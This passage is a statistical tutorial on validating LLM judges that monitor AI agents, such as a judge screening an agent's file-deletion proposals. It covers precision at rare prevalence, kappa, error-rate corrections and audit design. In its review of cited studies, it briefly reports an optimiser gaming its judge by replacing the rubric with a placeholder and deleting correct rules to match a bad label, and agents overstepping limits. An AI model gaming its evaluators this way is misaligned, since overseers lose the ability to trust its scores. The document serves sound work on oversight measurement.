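The researchers made half of the forty cases violations, which was a good choice for measuring the judge's two error rates. If 1% of the agent's real proposals broke the deletion rule, a random draw of 40 would contain no violation 67% of the time and exactly one 27% of the time, so researchers could hardly estimate sensitivity from it. To find twenty violations, they would have to draw and label about 2,000 proposals.

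Sensitivity depends only on the violating cases and specificity only on the acceptable ones. If the kinds of case within each class stay the same, changing the proportion of violating cases affects neither rate. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* illustrates this with 500,000 simulated tables. But the company also wants to know what share of the cases the judge flags will be real violations, and that share depends heavily on the proportion of violating cases.

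### Precision when violations are rare

Call the prevalence π, the sensitivity *s* and the specificity *c*. A share π*s* of all proposals is violating and flagged, and a share (1 − π)(1 − *c*) is acceptable and wrongly flagged. Bayes' rule then gives

precision = π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)(1 − *c*)).

Medical texts such as *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* call this the positive predictive value. For the judge in the forty-case study, with *s* and *c* both at 95%, 10,000 proposals would produce these alarms:

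| Prevalence | Real violations flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 500 | 2% |

At 1% prevalence, 100 of the 10,000 proposals are violating, and the judge flags 95 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, or 495, so only 95 of its 590 flags are correct.

The same result is easier to see in odds. A flag multiplies the odds of a violation by *s*/(1 − *c*), which is 19 for this judge at any prevalence. It raises the odds from 1:1 to 19:1 on the balanced set, but only from 1:99 to 19:99 in the stream.

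*StepShield* (2026) describes a real judge that looks for rogue agents and has almost the same error rates, with a sensitivity of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%. Its precision was about 60% on a test set where 8.1% of the cases were rogue. At 1% prevalence, the same rates would give a precision of about 15%.

A precision of 16% may still be good enough. If a person can check an alarm in a minute, the company spends about ten hours on 590 alarms and stops 95 wrongful deletions. If the judge instead blocks every flagged proposal automatically, 495 legitimate requests fail.

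The 16% precision estimate is also very uncertain. The interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0.1% to 25%, so precision at 1% prevalence could be anywhere from about 4% to 88%. Sensitivity matters much less. If subtle violations lowered it to 64%, precision would fall only to 11%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be below 1%, and showing that would require the judge to make no errors on more than 300 acceptable cases.

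### Cohen's kappa at different prevalences

Kappa falls with prevalence too, even though the judge's error rates don't change.

| Prevalence | Observed agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 50.0% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 95% | 78.8% | 0.76 |
| 1% | 95% | 93.2% | 0.26 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 94.8% | 0.03 |

When nearly every proposal is acceptable, two raters who each accept nearly everything will agree most of the time, even if neither looks at the proposals. Kappa subtracts this chance agreement, which leaves little room for the judge to do better than chance. By the usual labels for kappa, the judge's agreement is "almost perfect" on the forty cases but only "fair" in the stream.

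Some researchers therefore avoid kappa on skewed sets. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) instead uses raw agreement, PABAK (twice the raw agreement minus one) and Gwet's AC1. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) keeps kappa but adds raw agreement. Others choose kappa because their sets are skewed. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) calls it robust to class imbalance, and *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026) points out that it penalises a judge that always gives the majority verdict.

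Comparing the judge with one that never flags anything shows what each side has in mind. Here are their scores at 1% prevalence:

| Measure | Forty-case judge | Judge that flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 95% | 99% |
| PABAK | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Kappa | 0.26 | 0 |

Only kappa ranks the useless judge lower. Comparing kappas is therefore informative when two judges are tested on the same set, but misleading when one kappa comes from a balanced set and the other from a skewed set.

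Researchers can also blame too much on prevalence. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, compared judges with human annotators. For Gemini 3 Flash, kappa was 0.85 on violations in reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two kinds of violation that were rare. The paper attributes such negative values largely to the rarity of the violations. But the top half of the kappa formula can be rewritten as

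*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ = 2π(1 − π)(*s* + *c* − 1).

Low prevalence shrinks kappa towards zero but can't make it negative. Kappa is negative only if the judge flags a smaller share of the violating items than of the acceptable ones. Suppose that, out of 100 items, annotators flag one and the judge flags a different one. They agree on 98% of the items and kappa is −0.01, but the judge has missed the only violation. With only one violation, the miss may be bad luck, but the high raw agreement doesn't show that the judge can find violations.

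### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing between judges by balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity (*s*) and specificity (*c*), because it doesn't depend on prevalence. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, where J is Youden's J, *s* + *c* − 1, so the two measures rank judges in the same order. A judge that flags nothing has a J of 0, and the judge in the forty-case study has a J of 0.90 at any prevalence.

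Their argument concerns using judges to compare how often different models misbehave. The gap between the rates at which a judge flags two models is J times the gap between their true violation rates. If J is 0.5, a true gap of 10 percentage points shows up as a gap of 5.

The recommendation to choose judges by balanced accuracy was tested in 100,000 simulated scenarios, each with three judges and five models. In 75.2% of the scenarios, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked the models best. The figure was 67.5% for plain accuracy and 61.7% for F1, a common measure that combines precision and sensitivity. The simulated judges' error rates could lie anywhere from 0 to 100%, so about half of the judges were worse than chance. The advantage of balanced accuracy may be different when all the candidate judges are good.

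The judge with the higher balanced accuracy can be the worse choice for a company that has to handle the alarms. For example, two judges might each screen 10,000 proposals at 1% prevalence.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 99% | 85% |
| Specificity | 90% | 99% |
| Balanced accuracy | 94.5% | 92% |
| Violations caught | 99 | 85 |
| False alarms | 990 | 99 |
| Precision | 9% | 46% |

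Judge A catches 14 more violations and raises 891 more false alarms, or about 64 for each additional violation caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed violation causes.

Balanced accuracy, a rescaling of Youden's J, sets the relative weight of misses and false alarms even when nobody has chosen one. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, proves that choosing the highest J treats one missed case as equal to (1 − π)/π false alarms, where π is the prevalence. At 50% prevalence that is one false alarm, and at 1% it is 99. *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* describes J as giving the two kinds of error equal weight, which is true of their rates but not their counts. Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist who cares more about a missed cancer in women than in men just because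 the disease is rarer in women. He accepts J where its weights suit the purpose, such as cheap screening for a rare disease, and objects only to using it by default.

Even for comparing models, J leaves out the noise that false alarms add. Suppose one agent breaks the rule in 1% of its proposals and another in 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, a researcher would need about 19,900 proposals from each agent with judge A, but about 4,900 with judge B. Judge A preserves slightly more of the difference, but it needs more proposals because its false alarms add much more random variation. Collot and colleagues gave their simulated models violation rates between 1% and 50%, so few of their comparisons involved rates this low.

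Collot and colleagues acknowledge that a judge with higher balanced accuracy may have lower precision or more false alarms, and that a safety team may care mainly about sensitivity. They advise looking at the full table of verdicts as well as balanced accuracy. They also state their assumption that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it evaluates.

### Moving the cutoff

Some judges return a score, and the researchers choose the cutoff above which a proposal is flagged. A cutoff that works best on a balanced set is usually too low for a stream with few violations.

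The right cutoff depends on prevalence and on *k*, the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one missed violation. At any score, the likelihood ratio is how many times more common that score is among violating proposals than among acceptable ones. The judge should flag a proposal when the ratio exceeds

(1 − π) / (π*k*).

This rearranges a rule Smits gives for the slope of the curve relating sensitivity to the false-positive rate. Suppose the scores are accurate probabilities on the balanced set, so that 80% of the cases scored 0.80 are violating. A score of *q* then has a likelihood ratio of *q*/(1 − *q*), and the best cutoffs are as follows.

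| One missed violation is as bad as | Cutoff at 50% prevalence | Cutoff at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 20 false alarms | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| 99 false alarms | 0.01 | 0.50 |

A company that keeps the usual cutoff of 0.50 at 1% prevalence treats one wrongful deletion as being as bad as 99 unnecessary interruptions. That may be right for irreplaceable files.

Twenty acceptable cases are too few to show how often acceptable proposals score above 0.99, so the researchers need real proposals to set a high cutoff. They can run the judge on a few thousand, most of which don't need labels, without acting on its verdicts. Nearly all of these proposals are acceptable, so the share scoring above a cutoff is close to the false-positive rate at that cutoff. The company can then pick a cutoff that produces as many alarms as its staff can check, and use the twenty violating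 cases to roughly estimate the judge's sensitivity at that cutoff.

The Parkinson's study also describes a prevalence-matched cutoff, at which the share of people flagged equals the share who have the condition. Misses and false alarms are then about equal in number, so they cancel out in the total. The study recommends this cutoff for estimating how common a condition is, but not for screening individuals.

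A judge that returns only a verdict has no score cutoff to adjust. Researchers can change the prompt to ask for stricter or more lenient verdicts, but they then have to measure both error rates again.

### Estimating how often the agent breaks the rule

The share of proposals that the judge flags is a poor estimate of the violation rate. At 1% prevalence, the judge in the forty-case study flags 5.9% of proposals, almost six times the true rate. In general, the flag rate *F* is

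*F* = π*s* + (1 − π)(1 − *c*).

Rogan and Gladen solved this equation for π in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the result step by step:

π = (*F* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

If the judge flags 6% of the stream, the estimated violation rate is (0.06 − 0.05)/0.90, or 1.1%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this correction for LLM judges. The paper counts a correct response as positive, so its sensitivity is the specificity used here, and vice versa. Under that convention, the judge accepts 94% of proposals and the corrected share of acceptable ones is (0.94 − 0.05)/0.90, or 98.9%, which leaves the same 1.1% unacceptable.

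They also show how to account for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. In simulations with 1,000 judged items and 200 labelled ones, their 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did. For 10,000 proposals with a 6% flag rate and the forty labelled cases, their method gives an interval from 0% to about 8%. More than 99% of the variance comes from having only twenty acceptable cases, so screening another million proposals would hardly narrow the interval.

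A medical example from Edwards and colleagues has the same difficulty. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The test's specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

A balanced set therefore uses labelled cases inefficiently for this purpose. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of labelled cases between the classes. With a 6% flag rate and equal error rates, a set of 200 should have about 188 acceptable cases and 12 violating ones. This lowers the standard error to 1.8 points, from 2.4 with an even split.

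### A violation rate below zero

Suppose the judge flags only 4% of the stream. The formula then gives (0.04 − 0.05)/0.90, or −1.1%.

With 10,000 proposals, chance variation in the flag rate is about 0.2 points, too little to explain the observed rate. If the judge flagged 5% of acceptable proposals, it would flag at least about 5% of any stream, however few violations the stream contained. The false-positive rate in the stream must therefore be lower than the 5% measured on the forty cases. Edwards and colleagues say that such assumed error rates are incompatible with the observed rate and that researchers should stop considering them.

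So the negative number is useful. If a judge flags violating proposals more often than acceptable ones, its false-positive rate is no higher than its overall flag rate. Without labelling any real proposals, the company has learned that the judge's false-positive rate is at most about 4%, whereas the forty cases were consistent with a rate as high as 25%. The violation rate can't be much above 4% either, unless the judge misses many violations.

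Researchers often replace a negative estimate with zero. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of alarms from vibrating machinery, does this for groups of alarms. If researchers publish the zero without the original number, readers will take it as evidence that there were no violations, when it may only be the result of assuming the wrong error rate.

Another approach is to estimate the violation rate and both error rates together, using the flag rate to correct the error-rate estimates. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) do this in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, restricting the error rates to a range supported by the labelled data. Their version treats the labelled items as a random sample from the same source, so it would need changing for a test set built to be half violations. With that change and no restriction on the error rates, the best fit to a 4% flag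 rate would be a false-positive rate of 4% and no violations, though a small violation rate would fit almost as well.

A company that only wants to know whether the violation rate is below a limit may not need to estimate the rate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into a flag rate. For a limit of 2%, the judge's flag rate should be below 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.02, or 6.8%. The test then subtracts a margin for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. With only forty labelled cases, the margin is 7.9 points, which puts the required flag rate below zero, so no result from the stream could pass.

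### When error rates don't carry over

All of these corrections assume that the judge flags violating proposals at the same rate in the stream as in the labelled set, and that the same holds for acceptable proposals. Only the mix of the two classes may change. Lee and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable when the judge and the prompt stay the same, but acknowledge that it can fail if length, style or type of prompt affects the judge differently in the two sets.

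*Remembering More, Risking More* allows a test of the assumption because it reports one judge's errors separately for two synthetic datasets and the Enron emails. When checking for violations in responses that draw on stored memories, the judge wrongly flagged about 17% of the acceptable items in a synthetic medical dataset, 29% in a synthetic university dataset and 1% in Enron. According to the paper, the judge was too quick to flag ordinary professional work in the synthetic data. The datasets also cover different kinds of work, so the use of synthetic data may not explain the whole gap.

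The judge's flag rate on Enron was about 11%, and the true violation rate was about 10%. If researchers had used the medical dataset to correct the flag rate, they would have estimated a violation rate of about −7%.

An error in the judge's false-positive rate distorts the estimated violation rate most when violations are rare. For the judge in the forty-case study, an error of one percentage point in the false-positive rate shifts the estimate by about 1.1 points, which is as large as the estimate itself. An error of one point in sensitivity shifts it by about 0.01 points.

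A weak judge makes matters worse, because the correction divides by J, which is small when the judge is weak. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used judges to compare two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on MMLU-Pro questions. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened the false deficit to 33.0 points, with an interval of 19.4 to 49.3.

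The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so no single set of rates could suit both. Correcting each model separately removed the confident wrong answer, but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model before sharing a correction, and not sharing it if J clearly differs. A shared correction can still be wrong when the difference is small. In mathematics, the difference in J could have been due to chance and the two models were nearly equal, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

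Researchers can estimate error rates separately for kinds of proposal that the judge handles differently, such as single-file and multi-file deletions. *From Alarms to Probabilities* uses separate assumed false-positive rates for its human reviewers, 5% to 10% for groups of clear cases and 15% to 30% for a group with many hard ones. Shen and colleagues divided items by the judge's confidence, which lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative they tried. Forty cases are too few to divide this way.

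### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, the correction that Arawjo uses, does not require separate estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity, but its labelled sample must come from the same stream as the unlabelled data.

In the forty-case study, the judge missed one violation and raised one false alarm, so the average difference between labels and verdicts is zero. The method adds this difference to the flag rate, so a researcher who used the forty cases as the labelled sample would leave the 6% flag rate unchanged. The errors cancel on the balanced set, but in the stream false alarms outnumber misses by 99 to 1. Lee and colleagues show this bias in simulations and prefer the Rogan-Gladen formula because it allows the share of violations to differ between the labelled sample and the stream.

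When the labelled sample does come from the stream, prediction-powered inference is more precise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove this for large samples in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They also study PPI++, an improved version that gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. For a judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity and unlimited verdicts, their formulas give the following variances, relative to a variance of 1 for counting the violations in the human-labelled sample without using the judge.

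| Method | 50% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1 | 1 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.23 | 5.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.20 | 4.8 |
| PPI++ | 0.19 | 0.86 |

At 50% prevalence, adding the judge's verdicts makes each human label as informative as about five human labels used alone. At 1%, both simple corrections give less precise estimates than the human labels alone, because the judge's false alarms add more noise than its verdicts remove. PPI++ still reduces the labelling needed by about 14%.

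Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the Rogan-Gladen correction beats human labels alone. This judge meets it only when the violation rate is between about 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels at any true rate. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark.

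### Auditing the stream

Labelling a random sample of proposals is inefficient when violations are rare, because people spend nearly all their time on acceptable ones. An audit instead uses the judge's flags to direct their effort. People label all the flagged proposals, or a random sample of them, and a random sample of the unflagged ones.

Suppose the judge flags 590 of the month's 10,000 proposals. Reviewers check all 590 and find 95 violations, so they know the precision is 16% without assuming anything about error rates. They also check 300 of the 9,410 unflagged proposals. If a share *v* of that sample is violating, the estimated number of violations in the month is

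95 + 9,410 × *v*.

The reviewers have labelled 890 proposals. If the judge really missed 5 violations, the standard error of the estimated violation rate is about 0.13 percentage points. Labelling a random sample of 890 proposals would give a standard error of 0.33 percentage points.

The audit is much less informative about sensitivity. If there were 5 violations among the 9,410 unflagged proposals, the audit's sample of 300 would contain none of them about 85% of the time. Even if the reviewers find none in the sample, 1% of the unflagged proposals could still be violations. That would be about 94 missed violations, and the judge's sensitivity could be as low as 50%. If the reviewers checked only flagged proposals, they would have no evidence about missed violations, however long they continued.

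Reviewers' mistakes matter most in the unflagged sample. If they wrongly call 1% of acceptable proposals violations, they will report about three false misses in 300, which scales up to 94 in the whole stream. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent miss. As in the relabelling, the reviewers shouldn't know the judge's verdicts, so the company has to mix flagged and unflagged proposals.

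If the judge gives scores, the company can find more misses by sampling more heavily just below the cutoff. It must then weight each reviewed proposal by the inverse of its chance of selection, or the estimate will be too high. The company can pool its monthly samples as long as the agent, the judge and the kinds of request stay the same. If it reviewed 300 unflagged proposals a month for ten months and confirmed no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%, or about 9 missed violations a month.

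## Reporting a small study, and reviewing someone else's

The forty-case study might end with the sentence "Our cases are author-written and balanced." This is true, but a reader of the 95% result still can't tell whether anyone else would label the cases the same way, or how well the judge would do where violations are rare.

*What Limits Us?* (2026), an analysis of limitations sections in language-processing research, found that 75% of papers suggested future work, but only 5% warned readers against overclaiming, misreading the results or using them too early. The NeurIPS conference checklist, which *probly* (2026) reproduces, has separate questions on whether the claims match the results and whether the paper discusses its limitations. Under the checklist's guidelines, claims should reflect how far the results generalise. But an author can answer both questions with "Yes" and a section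 number, without connecting the claims to the limitations.

One way to test a stated limitation is to imagine deleting it from the paper. If the abstract wouldn't need to change, the limitation hasn't narrowed the claim.

### Rewriting one sentence

Suppose the researchers have outsiders relabel the cases and then rewrite their sentence:

> We wrote all forty cases ourselves, from ten templates, and made half of them violations. Two people who manage shared files at another company relabelled every case from the written rule alone. They agreed with each other on 37 cases, and a third outsider settled the other three. Under the outsiders' final labels, six of our violations are acceptable requests. The judge matches 38 of our labels and 34 of the outsiders'. By their labels, it catches all 14 violations but wrongly flags 6 of 26 acceptable requests. We therefore claim only that the judge follows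 the rule as we read it, not that it is ready to screen real requests. If 1% of real requests were violations and these error rates held, about 4% of the judge's flags would be correct.

The relabelling also removes the finding that the judge let a forbidden deletion through, because the one violation the judge missed is among the six cases the outsiders consider acceptable. That finding was the most modest of the four claims a small study can support, and the original sentence didn't indicate that it was in doubt.

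Researchers who have done no check can still narrow the claim by writing, "Nobody outside the project has labelled these cases, so 95% is the judge's agreement with our own reading of the rule." This takes no extra work, and the sentence belongs next to the 95% in the abstract.

### What to report, in order

Readers need to know where the cases and labels came from before they can interpret a score, so the list starts there.

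| What to report | Entry for the forty-case study |
|---|---|
| Who wrote the cases, and from what | The researchers, from the deletion rule, without any real requests |
| Who labelled them | The researchers, then three outsiders who saw only the rule and the cases |
| Agreement before discussion | The first two outsiders agreed on 37 of 40 |
| Number of templates | 10, with four cases each |
| Both error rates, with counts | Author labels: missed 1 of 20, wrongly flagged 1 of 20. Outside labels: missed 0 of 14, wrongly flagged 6 of 26 |
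| Best surface-only score | 31 of 40 author labels, by flagging every case that contains "urgent" |
| Prevalence assumed | 50% in the set, 1% in the estimate of precision |
| Whether the prompt was tuned on the cases | No. The researchers tried four versions on 12 practice cases and changed nothing after the test |

"Who labelled them" should describe the people, as *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) does. Its six raters were the first author, three unpaid volunteers and two language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper gives the judge's agreement with each group and with all six together, so a reader can ignore the models or the author.

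In the same study, the judges make several small decisions about each response, and a program combines them into a final label. The researchers validated the final labels, from which they had calculated their results, because the combination could be wrong even if most of the small decisions were right. Likewise, if the company's judge first decided who owns a file and then whether the owner had agreed, the table should report error rates for the final verdict.

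### What other checklists ask

A longer form appeared in September 2026. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, set out 45 questions on five cards, which cover the context, the criteria, the trial phase, the final judge and its evaluation. They ask a good deal that the table above leaves out:

- who the evaluation is for, and what background the people running it have
- whether anyone should evaluate the property at all, what the criteria miss and whose values they embed
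- the judge's model family, version, size, settings and date of access, with the full prompt
- the cost of running it
- which models and prompts the researchers tried, how each did, and what made them stop
- when somebody will test the judge again or retire it
- what harm a wrong result could do, and how the judge compares with other ways of doing the job.

A small study should report at least the model version, the date and the full prompt, because a company can change or withdraw a commercial model without notice. It should also describe any tuning in detail, not just state whether there was any. If readers know that the researchers tried ten prompts, and how each scored, they can estimate how much choosing the best prompt inflated the reported result.

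However, no card covers prevalence, the number of templates or agreement between annotators. The cards do have headings for how the researchers made the test set, what baselines they used and whether they give results in more detail than an average. A researcher could report all the missing items under those headings, but could also fill in every card and still leave a reader unable to calculate precision. Chehbouni and colleagues developed the cards around summarisation, safety training and data labelling, and they don't report testing whether filling in the cards leads to better studies.

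*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and the pattern of disagreements instead of one overall correlation. It also recommends keeping a measure that involves no judge. For the file store, that measure could be the number of owners who ask IT to restore a deleted file.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) recommends correcting agreement for chance, using at least two contrasting benchmarks, and measuring consistency and bias together. Two judges in that study gave very similar results when rerun (reliability above 0.95) but were strongly biased by the order of the answers. A company with its own rule has no second benchmark, but a sample of real proposals would serve the same purpose.

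The first item on the checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) is whether a method without a language model would do as well. For the deletion rule, a program could compare the person asking with the listed owner, which would leave only the quoted messages to the judge. The survey behind the checklist also shows why "Did you validate the judge?" is not a specific enough question. Of the 33 papers surveyed, 23 compared the judge with human or reference labels and 8 did not evaluate it at all. But one of the 23 used its judge in five languages and compared it with human ratings only in English, where a check was least needed.

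### Reviewing a study of self-improving agents

Vansh Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, from September 2026, is a good paper to practise on because Wahi is unusually frank about its weaknesses. The paper describes systems in which one language model, the optimiser, rewrites another model's prompt. A judge scores the result, and the system keeps the prompts that score best. Nine of the ten test suites consist of contract and compliance questions. The tenth contains 54 code repositories, which the judge rates from 1 to 5.

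Wahi's central claim is that an LLM judge should not have the final say in such a loop, because the optimiser will exploit its errors. The evidence is eleven kinds of failure, each supported by an incident. In one, the optimiser replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then lacked the expected ratings, and the scoring program silently recorded a 3 for everything. The constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system promoted the broken prompt. In another, a data-loading fault had marked a contract as compliant although it lacked the required tax clauses, and the optimiser deleted the correct tax rules from the agent's prompt to match that label. Elsewhere, agents that had access to stored answers passed every case.

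This evidence is enough to show that such failures happen, because that takes only one confirmed incident of each kind. It can't show how common they are, and Wahi tells readers not to infer their frequency from it.

A second claim, from Wahi, is that rewriting the rubric did not improve the judge, but making it give its reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. The first five versions of the rubric matched the reference score on 23 to 25 of the 54 repositories, and the version that put reasons first matched 28. That is a gain of five repositories over the worst earlier version, but three over the original rubric.

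Wahi doesn't give the paired results, but a reviewer can assume the most favourable case, in which the new order lost none of the earlier matches. McNemar's exact test then gives p-values of 0.06 for the gain of five and 0.25 for the gain of three. The average error also fell, from 0.72 to 0.57, so the improvement may well be real. But Wahi calls it "the only reliable gain" in the abstract, while warning in the limitations section that no result should be read as statistically significant.

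The labels weaken this claim further. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 repositories. A model scored the other 39, after Wahi had tuned it to come within 0.3 points of the engineers on average. Wahi explains this at length and declines to call the whole set expert human labels, but elsewhere the paper still describes the result as agreement with "human experts" across all 54 repositories.

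The mixed labels also make it hard to tell whether a judge prompt was overfitted. The prompt was tuned on 15 repositories, apparently the ones with human scores, and reached 80% agreement on those but only 51.9% on all 54. If it matched 12 of the 15 both times, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, but the labeller changed along with the repositories, and either change could have caused it.

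Finally, Wahi claims that a set of mechanical checks contained the failures. Over roughly fifty rounds of optimisation, these checks logged 13 rejections or reversals. No comparable system ran without the checks, so the count doesn't show how much damage they prevented. One of the 13 also appears to be the placeholder incident, but Wahi says the automatic gate promoted that prompt and a person caught it.

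Wahi would defend a claim of generalisation only for the largest suite, where one optimisation run raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on 19 held-out ones.

Reporting counts would also have shown whether two pass rates were based on the same number of cases. In one compliance suite, the optimiser learned to fill the agent's explanations with terms the judge favoured, and the pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. No compliance suite has a number of cases that could produce both percentages, so the two rates probably come from different sets.

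The limitations section covers the model-set labels, the single model family, the single runs, the small suites, the two subject areas and the private system that nobody else can run. Wahi considers repeating the reordering experiment with another model family the most valuable next step. Without any new runs, Wahi could also count the exact matches in all six rounds separately for the 15 human-scored repositories and the 39 model-scored ones. If most of the five extra matches are among the 39, the new order mainly made the judge agree more with another model. If several are among the 15, the claim about human experts has some support.

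This split would not settle whether the judge was overfitted, because the 15 repositories differ from the rest both in who scored them and in whether Wahi tuned the judge on them. To settle that, engineers would have to score perhaps a dozen of the other 39.

### A table for reviewers

Reviewers often disagree. Bean and colleagues had two people review each of 46 papers with the same 30-question form, and agreement averaged a kappa of 0.52 across the questions. A reviewer should therefore cite the number or sentence behind each objection so that the authors and other reviewers can check it.

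Bean and colleagues also show how to end a review, using the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that many researchers use to test reasoning. They conclude that it is generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but that its authors should explain more clearly how this performance relates to logical reasoning in general. This is easier to act on than a remark that the benchmark has limited validity.

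The table applies the same approach to small judge studies. The last column gives the claim that remains if the check confirms the problem.

| Symptom | Likely threat | Cheapest check | Claim that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people wrote the cases, the labels and the prompt | Circular agreement | Have outsiders relabel every case blind | The judge follows the authors' reading |
| A model set some of the labels | Agreement with a model, not with people | Score human-labelled and model-labelled cases separately | The judge agrees with the labelling model |
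| Careful readers split on the same few cases | A term with two meanings | Score the judge under each reading | The judge follows one named reading |
| Nobody has read the generated text | Broken cases | Read 20 raw items per condition | None, until the authors repair the cases |
| Violating cases are longer or share a word | A surface cue | Score a rule that uses only that feature | The judge can fail, if it made a confirmed error |
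| Every case is short and states all the facts | Cases easier than real ones | Compare them with a sample of real proposals | The judge handles plain cases |
| Many cases come from few templates | Too little independent evidence | Recalculate the interval for several within-template correlations | The score describes these templates |
| The paper gives percentages without counts | One kind of error hidden, or rates from different sets | Ask for the full table of verdicts against labels | Only what the counts support |
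| The authors quote precision from a balanced set | Violations rarer in use | Recalculate precision at 1% prevalence | The two error rates on these cases |
| The authors revised the prompt after seeing the score | A result chosen for its luck | Run the final prompt once on new templates | The judge can do well on cases used to tune it |
| One judge leads another by a few cases | Chance | Count the cases on which they differ | The judges gave different verdicts on those cases |
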